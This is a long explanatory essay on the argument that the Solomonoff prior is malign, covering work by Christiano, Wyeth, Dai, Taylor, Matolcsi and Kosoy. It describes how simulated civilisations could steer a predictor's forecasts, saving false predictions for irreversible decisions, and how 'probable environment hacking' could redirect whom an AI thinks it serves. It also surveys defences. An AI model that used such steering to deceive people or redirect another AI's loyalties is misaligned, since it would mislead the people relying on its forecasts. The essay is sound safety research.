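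The argument also applies to AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a mixture like M to choose actions as well as to predict. AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as input, so a program that runs a world must also specify where in that world the actions appear. The inhabitants can pick two simple places, one to watch and one to write to. If what appears in the first place looks like the actions of an agent they want to influence, they write that agent's observations in the second, with whatever changes suit them. This takes little effort, because they can do other things until something appears. The actions may also reveal which agent it is. The inhabitants of a world in M never get such a signal, so they have to rely on inference.

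### What the inhabitants can infer and M cannot

Each deterministic program prints only one sequence, so the inhabitants have to decide which camera's data to copy. If they choose at random from a long list of cameras, each one has only a small chance of being the target, which reduces the weight of the steered hypothesis for that camera.

The anthropic update shortens the list. The inhabitants assume that someone is using a predictor, whose prior favours their world, on data that matter, and they consider only the data such a person might have. They lose little by assuming this, because if it is false, nothing they write has any effect.

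For example, suppose the inhabitants know of 2^60 data streams that somebody might feed to a predictor. If they chose evenly among all of them, each would have a probability of 2^(−60), which corresponds to 60 bits. But in most programming languages, the program for the inhabitants' world is too long to have any influence. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a version of M that gives the inhabitants a large weight. Ignoring the other worlds removes 20 to 30 bits. If only one decision in a thousand is worth influencing, ignoring the rest removes another 10. The list then contains only 2^20 to 2^30 streams, so the probability of choosing the engineers' camera rises to between 2^(−30) and 2^(−20), or 20 to 30 bits.

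The engineers know that they are using M, in a particular language, for an important decision. M's prior depends only on the language, so it cannot reflect this knowledge, and it gives weight to programs that print data nobody will feed to a predictor. The camera may later film the computer that runs M, but by then the prior has already penalized the direct hypothesis for all the code it needs to pick out this camera from every other place in its world.

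A program could in principle make the anthropic update without any inhabitants, by searching possible worlds for people who use M and copying their data. Nothing in this program would make it deviate from that data. But Christiano points out that the program would need a description of M's own programming language, written in that language. Even a simple interpreter like this is much longer than the programs for the simplest worlds. The inhabitants can discover the language by studying their physics, so the program that runs their world doesn't have to include a description of it.

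One critic of Christiano's argument doubts that the inhabitants avoid this disadvantage. The critic argues that any world with advanced life can also support general computation, so simple worlds that develop into computers should be at least as common as simple worlds that develop into civilisations. The next section compares the weights of the two kinds of program, including which kind is shorter.

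### Where a program reads its predictions

In the Game of Life, an output channel could be the state of a particular cell that the program reads every thousand steps, whether a certain pattern is present in a certain region, or whether the total number of live cells is odd. For our own world, Xu imagines a channel that opens in the year 2100 and prints a 1 or a 0 every hour, depending on whether there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. People could control that channel, but the channel has almost no weight because its description is so long.

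The inhabitants therefore look for channels that are short and controllable. A cell that was alive at the start is easier to specify than an arbitrary one, because the program's starting state already includes it. Reading a cell directly is simpler than reading it and reversing the result. The inhabitants can estimate each channel's weight from many comparisons like these.

The inhabitants can send the same message through several channels. The weights of programs that print the same sequence add together, so a message on eight equally short channels has eight times the weight of a message on one, a gain of 3 bits. A ninth channel with a description 10 bits longer would add only about 0.01% to the total. The shortest channels therefore provide nearly all the available influence, and the inhabitants may need to control only a few small regions. If two channels would require the same place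 to be in different states, the inhabitants can choose one at random, with probabilities proportional to the channels' weights.

Christiano also suggests that the inhabitants could build vast numbers of recording devices, arrange matter in star-sized clumps, or run physics experiments at energies that never occur naturally. These would affect the output of programs that look for the most common recording, the largest structures or the most energetic events.

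A program also has to specify when reading starts. The simplest channels start at time zero, long before there are any inhabitants. They print data from the early world, which almost certainly doesn't match the camera, so M soon discards them. Specifying an arbitrary later moment takes one more bit each time the range of possible moments doubles. Picking out one second from the first ten billion years takes about 58 bits.

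But the inhabitants can prepare for a moment that is easy to describe. A program can express the number 10^100, which has 333 binary digits, with a short formula. The program could also wait for a signal, such as the first hundred prime numbers appearing at a certain place. This signal has a short description and is very unlikely to occur by chance, so the inhabitants can write it whenever they are ready. If the program reads only at enormous intervals, they also have plenty of time to think between bits.

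The direct hypothesis also needs a longer program, because it must specify when the camera's data begin. Only the difference between the two added lengths affects the odds. This difference probably favours the inhabitants, because they can choose a date that a program can describe easily, whereas the engineers switched the camera on without considering this.

Physics may prevent the inhabitants from controlling some simple channels. Most of our universe is too far away for any signal from Earth to reach. A program might also read a cell at every step, faster than any machine could change it. Xu suggests that the inhabitants could calculate a message in advance and then broadcast it at high speed, or settle for the simplest channel they can control. Christiano points out that the direct hypothesis has the same difficulty, because a camera on a particular planet is not a simple channel either.

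### Whether the inhabitants can know where to write

The critic also argues that the inhabitants could never find the channel. The objection uses a standard definition of M, in which each Turing machine has separate input, work and output tapes. The input tape supplies random bits, the work tapes hold the modelled world, and the machine can write on the output tape but never reads it. Nothing on the output tape can therefore affect the modelled world, so the inhabitants cannot find any trace of what their world has printed.

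The inhabitants can learn from their physics how the machine changes its work tapes, but separate instructions control the output tape, and M's prior treats the two sets of instructions as independent. Consider a machine with ten internal states, one input tape and two work tapes, each of which shows a 0 or a 1, giving 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 possible situations. In each situation, the machine may write a 0, a 1 or nothing, so there are 3^80 possible output rules, or about 10^38. Everything the inhabitants can observe is equally compatible with all of these rules. Even if they discover that one internal state is mainly responsible for organising their world, that state is no more likely than the others to write the output.

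Intelligence doesn't help with this kind of uncertainty. If nobody can observe a quantity, no method of guessing it is right more often than always guessing its most likely value. Inhabitants who build a beacon treat one place as special without evidence that it is, so according to the critic they can guess no better than the prior over channels allows.

The critic adds that the little the inhabitants can infer suggests that the output depends on the most complicated features of their world, such as their society. Their attempt is most likely to matter if their world has a large posterior weight, which means that no program that prints the same bits is much shorter. If the output depended only on events in a quiet, simple region, a much shorter program could probably reproduce it. Changing the complicated features would take a lot of resources, and most of the other inhabitants would object.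 At best, a would-be manipulator could try to make the world go the way they want observers to think worlds go, for example by rewarding virtue so that observers conclude that virtue is rewarded.

Someone could design a program whose inhabitants irrationally but correctly believe that a certain place controls the output. But the instructions that produce this belief would make the program longer, and the inhabitants' reasoning would play no part in finding that place.

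Christiano accepts that the inhabitants cannot observe the channel and that no guess can beat the prior, but he thinks they can ignore most of the output rules. Almost all of the 3^80 rules print a jumbled record of the whole computation. The inhabitants can't send a message through these rules, but the rules don't print anyone's camera data either. To read one spot on a moving hard drive, a program needs a lot of extra machinery on top of its physics, so the direct hypothesis also depends on a very rare rule. M's data eliminate the programs that print nonsense. The predictor's output then depends on how the remaining weight divides between rules that read a camera directly and rules that read something the inhabitants control.

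Christiano illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose one output rule in 2^1000 reads a particular camera, while one in 2^600 reads the most energetic events in the world. If the inhabitants encode a message in those events, their chance of having chosen the right channel is only one in 2^600, but this is still 2^400 times the share of rules that read the camera. The inhabitants have this advantage because they write only where a short rule can read and where they can send structured data, while the people who built the camera weren't trying to make it easy for a program to find.

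The critic also notes that for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally likely machine that writes a 0. Christiano replies that this symmetry also halves the weight of the direct hypothesis, and that it doesn't scramble the message. Suppose the inhabitants know that the camera's data begin 0110, and they want M to predict a 1 next. They write 01101, using photons of one frequency for 0 and another for 1. A program that reads the frequencies the wrong way round prints 10010, so M discards it because its first bit is wrong. The programs that survive the first four bits all give the intended fifth bit.

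The critic's result about guessing limits how often the inhabitants choose the right channel, but it doesn't by itself refute Christiano's argument, which requires only that they do so more often than a rule happens to read the camera. The critic later accepted that the inhabitants have some influence over the output. If they write a particular string of 1,000 bits somewhere in their world, the output becomes more likely to contain it, because outputs tend to be simple relative to the world that produces them. But the critic still thinks this influence would be slight and imprecise.

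Christiano and the critic disagree about whether a rule for finding something the inhabitants can write to is much shorter than a rule for finding important data directly. Christiano considers this extremely likely. A program could look for the sequence that appears most often, or for the most energetic events, and both rules seem much shorter than a definition of data on which someone bases an important decision. The critic's first, tentative estimate is that the two kinds of search differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits, because a program that looks for deliberate messages must also recognise them, decode them and decide what to do when they conflict. Neither has derived these estimates from a particular programming language, so they remain intuitions about the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

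### Why the inhabitants would make the attempt

The inhabitants might gain a great deal from influencing another world. Xu gives the example of people who use M to decide which computer program to write and run next. The inhabitants could steer these people towards a program that promotes the inhabitants' values or recreates the inhabitants in the new world. Christiano imagines inhabitants who care about flourishing wherever it occurs and think the predictor's user may live in a more important world than theirs. He expects that some civilisations would predict accurately forever, but that most would eventually distort a forecast to serve some aim.

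Simulating other worlds in enough detail would take an enormous amount of computation, which the inhabitants could use for other things they value. Xu replies that they would need to do most of this computation only once and could reuse the results for many targets. They would need more computation if the use of M in other worlds depended on precise details of those worlds' history.

The inhabitants could also try to steer the predictor with a probability of only 1 per cent, which reduces the weight of the steered hypothesis by less than 7 bits. The critic objects that this reduces the expected benefit along with the expected effort. Someone who won't pay $100 for a pair of shoes gains nothing from a 1 per cent chance of buying them at that price. Christiano answers that influence isn't proportional to weight. If a steered hypothesis outweighs the direct one by 1,000 to 1, it controls 99.9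 per cent of the forecast. With a hundredth of that weight, it would still lead by 10 to 1 and control about 91 per cent. But this works only if the steered hypothesis starts with a large lead.

A deeper difficulty is that the inhabitants cannot physically affect the engineers' world. M's forecast depends on what the inhabitants' program prints, so their choices and the forecast are correlated. But causal decision theory ignores such correlations, so inhabitants who follow it may see no reason to write anything. Christiano expects this to be many people's main disagreement with the argument. If only a small fraction of civilisations act on such correlations, the weight of the steered hypotheses is multiplied by that fraction, and if none do, the argument fails.

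Christiano thinks the argument is strongest if the predictor's user simulates the early history of other civilisations to check what they commit to doing. A commitment then causally affects the user's beliefs, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to make it. This assumes that such reasoning about M is possible. But M is uncomputable and, as *Am I Confused about the Malign Universal Prior Argument* points out, nobody in a computable world can exactly simulate someone who uses it.

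The critic thinks that inhabitants who did believe in the predictor would be more interested in survival. They might conclude that their world exists only because its output has matched the data so far, and that someone will stop running it after the first wrong bit. The safest policy would then be to carry on as normal. The critic guesses that out of 32 civilisations that try to influence their output, 31 would be trying to survive. Christiano rejects the assumption that someone must be running their world. M is a mathematical object, and its users may only be reasoning about the programs in it, so there need not be a computer to switch off.

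Inhabitants of different worlds might want opposite things, so their influence could cancel out. If they expected this, they might not bother trying to influence the predictor. Xu gives two reasons why their influence may not cancel out. First, worlds with longer descriptions have so much less weight that a single world with a short description may have most of the influence over any particular version of M. Second, civilisations with different values will often care about different decisions. Even if a hundred equally influential civilisations wanted to control the same decision, each could try with a probability of 1 per cent, or they could agree to pursue a compromise.

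The inhabitants may also want to use a prior like M for their own decisions, and reasoners in other worlds could then deceive and steer them in the same way. Xu argues that our reasoning is evidence about how people in other worlds reason. If we conclude that M is dangerous and refuse to use it, they may do the same. If everyone refused, no forecasts would be worth steering, and nobody would spend resources trying.

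However, this doesn't make M safe. If nobody tried to steer M, people could use it without risk, but once they relied on it for important decisions, it would be worth steering again. As with a contrarian device, neither "M is safe" nor "M is dangerous" remains true if everyone believes it and acts accordingly. There may be an intermediate state in which a few civilisations use M and a few try to steer it.

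The symmetry also fails if some civilisations don't notice the danger or can't coordinate to avoid it. Xu imagines a world with so much computing power that people could start using a close approximation to M as soon as someone discovered it, before anyone had thought about the risks. Inhabitants of other worlds could then target that world even if every more cautious civilisation avoided M. If they took control of it, they could use it to write to still more predictors, though Xu is unsure whether this would add much influence.

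## Whether a steered hypothesis can outweigh the correct one

### The two costs in bits

Until the steered hypothesis deviates from the camera's data, its odds relative to the direct hypothesis depend only on the two description lengths. Each length is a sum of several terms.

The direct hypothesis loses weight for specifying the laws of our universe, its starting conditions and a pointer (the bridge rules that connect that universe to the camera's data). The steered hypothesis loses weight for specifying the inhabitants' world and an output channel, and because only a share of the inhabitants' effort goes to this camera.

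Nobody has worked out these lengths for a real programming language, so the numbers in this table are invented.

| Cost in bits | Direct hypothesis | Steered hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 200 | 100 |
| Pointer to the camera | 300 | none |
| Output channel | none | 250 |
| Share of effort spent on this camera | none | 50 |
| Total | 500 | 400 |

The steered hypothesis leads by 100 bits, so the odds in its favour are 2^100 (about 10^30) to 1. If the inhabitants then write something false, M almost certainly predicts it.

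A short enough pointer would reverse this result. Suppose a program could find the camera with a rule such as "the sensor connected to the most powerful predictor on the planet", and that this cut the pointer from 300 bits to 150. The direct hypothesis would then take 350 bits and lead by 50 bits, or odds of about 10^15 to 1. The steered hypothesis would gain nothing from the rule, because its inhabitants already find the camera by reasoning. Dividing the inhabitants' effort among more targets could also erase the steered hypothesis's original 100-bit lead, but it would take 2^100 times as many targets.

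Randomness in the data makes little difference. If the camera films a coin toss, the direct hypothesis gives each result a probability of ½. The inhabitants can't foresee the toss either, but they can write heads in half of their channels and tails in the other half, so both hypotheses lose one bit.

### A program that finds important data by itself

The steered hypothesis also competes with the honest program that searches possible worlds for important data and copies them. The critic from the previous section thinks this program is much shorter than one that relies on inhabitants, and gives these tentative estimates.

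| Requirement | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| Inhabitants evolve | 18 |
| The output starts late enough for them to control it | 18 |
| They guess the output channel correctly | 40 |
| They decide to copy important data | 15 |
| They eventually deviate from the data | 5 |
| Total for the steered program | 96 |
| Honest program that searches for important data | 30 |

Both programs must also pick out this camera from all the important data, but this takes the same number of bits for each, so it cancels. On these figures, the honest program leads by 66 bits. But the critic gave wide ranges, including 18 to 150 bits for guessing the channel and 18 to 100 for the honest program.

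Christiano objects to the first three rows. He would replace them with the shortest program that searches many worlds for a pattern that inhabitants could make in order to be found. The critic agreed that this would save many bits, and thought the two kinds of search might differ by 8 to 15 bits. Even if the inhabitants gained that full difference, the last two requirements would still count against them by 20 bits, which means that only about one civilisation in a million tries to steer M. The correct program would then lead by 5 to 12 bits.

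Christiano considers one in a million surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He also points out that the program can avoid most of the 15-bit penalty if it searches for signals that come mostly from would-be manipulators. With only the last 5 bits counted against it, the steered program would lead by 3 to 10 bits. The winner therefore depends on differences much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these guesses.

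The inhabitants can divide their effort among important decisions in the same proportions as the honest program does. If their program is shorter, it outweighs the honest one for every important decision, which would affect many users at once. If it is longer, they can still concentrate their effort on a few targets, but most users are safe.

### Rebuilding the user's world

Wei Dai proposed a version of the argument in which the inhabitants build the camera and its surroundings instead of writing bits in a channel. He was replying to Wyeth's *Responses to All Criticisms of AIXI* (2025), which argues that the idea of being in another civilisation's simulation only makes a hypothesis longer.

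Dai assumes for simplicity that the inhabitants' universe has the same laws as the user's and differs only in its starting conditions. The inhabitants have colonised their universe and run a trillion full-scale physical reconstructions of the user's planet. Hidden nanobots in each one can change crucial events.

Let P stand for the shared laws, S for the starting conditions of the user's universe and S′ for those of the inhabitants' universe. K(S | P) is the length of the shortest program for S when P is available for free. The two hypotheses then cost

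- direct: K(P) + K(S | P) + K(pointer to the real planet | P, S)
- reconstruction: K(P) + K(S′ | P) + K(pointer to a reconstruction | P, S′)

The laws take the same number of bits in both, so they cancel. If the starting conditions and the pointers also have similar lengths, each reconstruction has about as much weight as the real planet. The program doesn't have to describe the nanobots or the inhabitants' technology, because these develop from S′ under the laws P. A trillion is about 2^40, so the reconstructions together would outweigh the real planet by about 40 bits. Dai adds that this requires a fair share of civilisations to build reconstructions. If only one in a thousand did, the lead would fall to about 30 bits, which is still about a billion to one.

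A commenter on Wyeth's later essay argues that a trillion simulations don't get a trillion times the weight of one, because a program has to specify which simulation it reads. If all trillion are in one building, locating the building takes as many bits as it would for a single simulation, and choosing a simulation takes another 40 bits, which cancels the gain from their number. Dai's figure holds if the simulations are spread over places that are each as easy to specify as the real planet. A single simulation could get as much weight if its location were exceptionally easy to specify.

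Dai also argues that the weight of the reconstructions need not fall relative to the real planet as the user keeps seeing ordinary physics. The inhabitants can stop each reconstruction some time after intervening in it, and use the resources to start a new one that matches everything the user has seen so far. He concludes that the user should constantly expect departures from normal physics.

Each intervention that the user fails to observe removes some of the reconstructions' weight in M. New reconstructions cannot replace that weight indefinitely, because every reconstruction that the inhabitants will ever build already has its weight in M before any data arrive, and these weights have a finite sum.

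### What Wyeth concedes

In January 2025, Wyeth argued that simulators with different aims would intervene at different times and in different directions, and that the user would come to expect fewer interventions, following something like Laplace's rule. Under that rule, after a million opportunities with no intervention, the probability of an intervention at the next opportunity is about one in a million.

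Three months later, Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) accepted that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed". Wyeth had first thought that a program for the inhabitants' world would still have to specify the user's planet, and so could save no bits. But the inhabitants only want to influence decision-makers, so they can ignore every place without life, which M can't do. Wyeth uses an example of Kosoy's, in which the observations might come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust. The direct hypothesis needs bits to specify that the sensor is attached to a robot or a brain instead.

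Wyeth therefore reduces the question to whether the inhabitants' physics takes more bits to specify than a pointer to one particular predictor on one particular planet. He is unsure, but thinks the pointer can't take many more bits than the physics, so the steered hypothesis would not have a large lead. Intelligent life evolves in the inhabitants' world and spreads through it, so intelligence should have a short description given that physics, which makes the user's planet easy to pick out.

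He still thinks the argument requires a lot to be true. The inhabitants' world must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve in it without the program specifying what intelligence is, since a program that did could use the specification to find the user's predictor directly. Life must also evolve fairly quickly, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. The inhabitants must care a lot about other mathematical worlds, have enough computing power for the simulations, and perhaps coordinate with other would-be manipulators. Coordination could be difficult because they live in computable worlds and can't calculate M. The user's world must also be computable, and preferably simple, yet people there must be able to reason about the inhabitants.

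We can also count these demands in bits. As an invented example, suppose there are six independent demands and one world in eight meets each. Together they would subtract 18 bits, which would barely affect a 100-bit lead but would turn a 10-bit lead into an 8-bit deficit.

Wyeth's strongest objection is that a complete hypothesis about a reconstruction must specify when an intervention makes it depart from normal physics. The hypothesis can keep much weight only if that moment has a short description. There are fewer than 2^21 programs of 20 bits or less, so they can pick out at most about two million moments. Over 2^40 seconds, or about 35,000 years, that is fewer than one second in 500,000. Easily described moments become rarer as time passes, so the user should eventually learn that nobody is going to intervene.

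Wyeth considers this conclusion clear but of limited comfort. Description length grows very slowly with time, so the possibility of intervention could affect the user's forecasts for many years, especially around important events. He guesses that M probably isn't malign in practice.

### How many false forecasts a lead can pay for

The steered hypothesis loses weight whenever it predicts something false. If it consisted of a single program with a single output, one wrong bit would eliminate it, but the inhabitants can use several channels. Suppose they have 1,024 channels, each read by a different program of the same short length, and they write the false bit in 1,023 of them and the true bit in the last. Together, these programs give the true bit a probability of 2^(−10). When the true bit appears, only one program remains, and the steered hypothesis loses 10 bits relative to the direct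 one.

A lead of 100 bits is therefore enough for about ten such deviations. Before the tenth, the lead is still 10 bits, or 1,024 to 1, so M predicts the false bit with great confidence. After the tenth, the odds are even. The inhabitants could also deviate more often with less confidence each time, or less often with more confidence.

| Probability given to the truth | Bits lost each time | Deviations a 100-bit lead can pay for |
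|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1 | 100 |
| ¼ | 2 | 50 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | 10 |
| 2^(−50) | 50 | 2 |

The bound on M's total loss leads to the same limit. In the invented example, the direct hypothesis has 500 bits, so in a deterministic world M can lose at most about 500 bits over all time. By the time the steered hypothesis dominates the forecast, M has already lost about 400 bits, because it has given the data a total probability of about 2^(−400). False forecasts can therefore add at most about 100 bits of loss in total, however many civilisations cause them.

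However, a bound on the number of errors does not limit the harm one error can do. Suppose engineers use M for a million routine forecasts and ten irreversible decisions. Ten errors would give M an error rate of about 0.001 per cent, but the inhabitants could place all ten on the irreversible decisions. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, one participant argued from the error bounds that such a predictor would behave well. Another replied that hypotheses with goals of their own also predict very well on average, and can wait indefinitely before making a useful false prediction. The second participant offered perhaps $400 for a written explanation of how the bounds could rule out such hypotheses.

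The inhabitants lose nothing by making some false predictions. Suppose the engineers ask what would happen under each of two plans, and M predicts disaster under the better one. They choose the other plan and never learn that the prediction was false. A threat works in the same way, because it needn't be carried out as long as the predictor's user complies. A promise is harder for the inhabitants to fake, since the user will notice if the reward doesn't arrive. In a later note on his January essay, Wyeth calls the whole argument "an unnecessarily complicated example" of how a bad prior can prevent exploration.

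### Whether the belief is a mistake

Wyeth originally doubted that any of this should count as an attack, because if M correctly concludes that it may be in a simulation and that the simulators may interfere, its user should take that possibility seriously too.

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a case where such a conclusion could be correct. A distant superintelligence simulates many copies of somebody's AI system, so that the system cannot tell whether it is one of them. Suppose the system is meant to do what its programmers want, and identifies its programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. If it is probably in a simulation, the superintelligence is the most likely cause of those keystrokes, and so has changed who the system thinks it is working for without interfering with the real keyboard. Arbital calls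 this "probable environment hacking" and credits Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general suggestion.

The hack works only if the AI system reasons about the causes of what it observes and has goals that depend on those causes. The system must also expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens in our part of the universe and to use a logical decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as correlated with other agents' predictions of it. A superintelligence would prefer the system to believe in the simulations without having to run them. But if the system can predict the superintelligence well enough to detect a bluff, running the simulations is probably worth the small amount of computation.

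Participants in the discussion on that page disagree about whether the resulting belief is an error. One distinguishes a weak form of the problem, in which the system makes a few mistakes that people can correct, from a strong form, in which it is 99.999 per cent sure that it is in a simulation and makes tens of thousands of mistakes. This participant considers the strong form a failure of learning, because the system should stop expecting interference after a hundred false alarms. Even the weak form is dangerous, however, because many prediction systems could make the same mistake at once, before anyone corrects any of them.

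Another participant replies that the belief might be true. If the superintelligence really runs a million simulations, nearly all the systems that believe they are in one are right, so a safeguard that only removes false beliefs would not help.

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the same case without description lengths. In his story, humanity must either go to war with its alien neighbours or accept their unjust demands. Humanity would almost certainly win the war. It asks an honest Oracle, a superintelligent predictor, whether the President will approve of the outcome in ten years under each choice. The Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at the moment of a great decision takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulations for every real case. It also estimates that most simulators have values closer to the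 aliens' than to humanity's. Such simulators would show it a satisfied President if it advised surrender, and a dissatisfied one if it advised war. It therefore predicts that surrender will be more successful.

Matolcsi thinks the two arguments are otherwise the same. His simulators gain weight by running many simulations, while Christiano's inhabitants may need only one if it is in a place with a short description. If the universe is infinite, description length is needed to compare the infinitely many real Oracles with the infinitely many simulated ones. But he finds it strange that a moment should count for more because it is easy to describe. He illustrates this with a friend who believed that creating the hottest object in the known universe had made the experiences of people nearby more real.

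Matolcsi identifies two ways the Oracle's answer could fail its users even if the Oracle reasons soundly. First, the users may have different evidence from the Oracle. A farmer on a planet that the aliens take over points out that nobody would simulate his whole life just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle replies that he probably doesn't exist beyond the sentence it has just heard. Second, the users asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. Suppose the Oracle is in a simulation with probability 99.9 per cent, but the decision matters a million times more in the real world. When weighted by probability, the real case counts for 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, and the simulated case for about 1. The users should therefore act as if they were in the real world, even if they agree that they probably aren't.

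Wyeth now thinks that M does make a mistake. We know that anything reasoning about our universe is part of it, but M gives no extra weight to hypotheses in which a computer is using M. It would assign a low probability to running inside a robot, and may give weight to strange hypotheses that explain why it receives these observations and not others. Wyeth compares this to someone who believes that minds are separate from the physical world and argues, "I think, therefore God exists." Such a person finds it remarkable that they are a thinking being instead of a rock, so they suppose that another thinking being arranged it. Wyeth and Hutter have tried to state failures of this kind rigorously for variants of AIXI.

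In the invented example, this mistake could explain the steered hypothesis's entire lead. The direct hypothesis needs a 300-bit pointer in M because the pointer has to pick out one place among all those in the universe where data might come from. M's user knows that the data come from a camera connected to M. If that knowledge is worth more than 100 bits, the user should believe the direct hypothesis even though M gives the steered one more weight. This doesn't answer Matolcsi's argument, though, because his Oracle already knows that it is an Oracle and reasons from that. Whether the Oracle is right depends on the number of simulations that civilisations actually run and their reasons for running them.

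Some people think a better decision theory would solve the problem. If a predictor's user refuses to give in to simulators, the simulators have no reason to run the simulations. One participant in the discussion of Wyeth's essay therefore argues that the problem is mostly about decisions, not beliefs. Another objects that any decision theory needs a model of the situation, which the prior supplies. To an agent with such a prior, a steered hypothesis looks like an ordinary belief about the world, so the agent has no independent way to recognise it and set it aside.

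### How much follows in practice

One writer set out to show that M is mostly safe and ended up agreeing with Christiano, but concluded that it hardly matters. The writer estimates that specifying the laws of our universe may take only a few hundred bits, and the design of a simple computer at most a few thousand. Picking out one particular computer, with its own memories, from all the similar ones in the many branches of quantum mechanics could take about 10^8 bits. Which hypothesis gets more weight therefore depends almost entirely on how many bits each one needs to identify the user.

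If people in our universe use M only once, the inhabitants need little more than a description of our universe to find that user, and the steered hypothesis easily outweighs the correct one. Each doubling of the number of equally important uses adds a bit to the steered hypothesis. If everyone who resembled the user also used M, both hypotheses would have to specify one person from the same group, and the steered one would also have to describe the inhabitants' world. The most exposed user is the first person to discover M and make a momentous decision with it, particularly if they have never heard of the danger.

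But nobody has a device that calculates M. The writer points out that practical approximations ignore programs they can't run, and that a person or machine would find it very hard to predict the inhabitants' message by reasoning alone. Even if we knew what the inhabitants wanted, we would still have to work out how the next bit from the camera would help them get it. The writer allows for a few exceptions. For example, if someone built a bomb that would destroy the universe whenever M predicted a 1, we might guess the inhabitants would write a 0.

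## Changes to the predictor meant to prevent steering

### Telling the predictor where it is

Unlike M, the inhabitants can use the fact that somebody is feeding important data to a predictor with a particular prior. Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* goes through a series of repairs, starting with letting the predictor make this anthropic update itself. It would consider possible worlds that contain predictors like itself, keep the ones where a predictor has received the same data so far, and forecast what that predictor receives next. Researchers call this naturalized induction because the predictor treats itself as part of the world.

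Kosoy, commenting on Taylor's essay, suggests doing this indirectly, by letting hypotheses refer to the predictor's own source code using almost no bits. The direct hypothesis could then replace its long pointer to the camera with the instruction "find where this code is running and read its inputs". In the previous section's invented example, the direct hypothesis took 500 bits, 300 of them for the pointer, and the steered one took 400. If the new instruction takes 30 bits, the direct hypothesis falls to 230 bits, 170 fewer than the steered one.

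However, the inhabitants can also run the code. Taylor imagines alien civilisations that guess what data the users have collected, build naturalized predictors, and feed them those data followed by bits the aliens choose. If the aliens guess well, most of the predictors that have received the users' data are the aliens'. With a thousand alien predictors for every original, the users' predictor would assign a probability of 99.9 per cent to being one of the aliens', and would forecast the aliens' bits.

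In the invented example, the inhabitants no longer need a 250-bit output channel, because the same 30-bit instruction finds the code in their world. The steered hypothesis then takes 100 + 30 + 50 = 180 bits and leads by 50. Kosoy also suggests giving the predictor a model of physics that its hypotheses can use with few extra bits. If this shortened the direct hypothesis by 100 bits, the direct hypothesis would lead by 50 instead. But the change would not help against inhabitants whose universe has the same laws, since it would shorten their hypothesis by the same amount.

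The users might look for a way to tell simulations from reality. Taylor answers that the aliens can use real planets instead. She calls these planets zoos, and they work like Wei Dai's reconstructions. Everything on a zoo planet, including the predictor, is physically real, so a test for simulation can't distinguish it from a planet where life evolved naturally.

### Weighting predictors by their importance

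People on a natural Earth can usually affect much more of the universe than people in a zoo. Taylor therefore considers a predictor that gives more weight to places where its forecasts have more influence. The natural Earth could then outweigh the zoos even if they greatly outnumbered it, as the real world outweighed the simulations in Matolcsi's calculation.

The aliens could then exploit the measure of importance. If it counts the territory that a planet's people could settle, for example, the aliens could give each zoo access to a vast, worthless region that the measure overvalues, and the zoos would regain their majority. To prevent this, the designers would have to know which parts of the universe matter before they had a predictor to help them find out. Taylor is pessimistic about this, and reports that Christiano was too.

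Kosoy replies that nobody needs to write the measure by hand, because an agent with the right goals will account for the difference in influence when it chooses what to do. But somebody still has to give the agent those goals. If it infers them by watching a human teacher, as in inverse reinforcement learning, aliens who can steer its predictions about the teacher can also change the goals it learns.

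### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

Kosoy therefore divides the problem into two parts. First, the correct hypothesis must get a weight comparable to that of the steered ones, which is the purpose of the discount for source code. Second, the agent must act safely while both kinds remain plausible. It can be confident when they make the same predictions about the teacher, but should otherwise be uncertain, and Kosoy would have it give those uncertain times little weight when inferring what the teacher wants. She thinks it could then learn the teacher's instrumental goals (things the teacher wants as a means to something else) for the period in which the hypotheses agree.

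A comment on Taylor's essay compared it to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a learner must either predict accurately or decline to predict. A simple version shows why steered hypotheses cannot keep such a learner silent forever. Suppose 1,000 deterministic hypotheses remain, one of which is true. The learner stays silent whenever they disagree, and then observes the outcome. Each disagreement eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner stays silent at most 999 times. The inhabitants could silence it on the 999 most important occasions, but silence usually does less harm than a false forecast.

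The guarantee fails if the true hypothesis is not among the thousand. If steered hypotheses lead the true one by 100 bits, a learner that ignores everything less than a billionth as likely as the leading hypothesis has discarded the truth. A learner that includes hypotheses 2^100 times less likely than the leader may have so many that it almost never makes a prediction. The argument also requires the learner to see the outcome, and it cannot see the outcome of a plan that the users reject.

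### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel later developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a fuller theory of an agent that looks for itself in the world. Kosoy outlines it in Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

An ordinary predictor's hypotheses describe what it will observe. Kosoy argues that some absurd beliefs therefore need only a short description. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI system's camera and every pixel goes black. The hypothesis that a constant of physics changes whenever all the pixels are black is only slightly longer than one without this exception, because "all the pixels are black" is a short description of the input. A hypothesis about the universe as a whole would need a long description of one particular camera to include the same exception.

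A physicalist agent uses the second kind of hypothesis, which describes a universe without reference to the agent's point of view. The agent searches each universe for places where its source code is running and expects to observe the inputs the code receives there. It more or less ignores universes that never run its code.

The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory deals with environments that match none of the agent's hypotheses exactly. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, including all mixtures of its members, rather than a single distribution. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst case over that set. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least this worst-case value. For example, suppose the even-numbered bits of a sequence follow a simple rule, but the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern that no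 hypothesis contains. A Bayesian predictor may fail to learn even the simple rule, because its errors on the odd bits distort the weights of its hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can include every distribution in which the even bits follow the rule, whatever the odd bits are.

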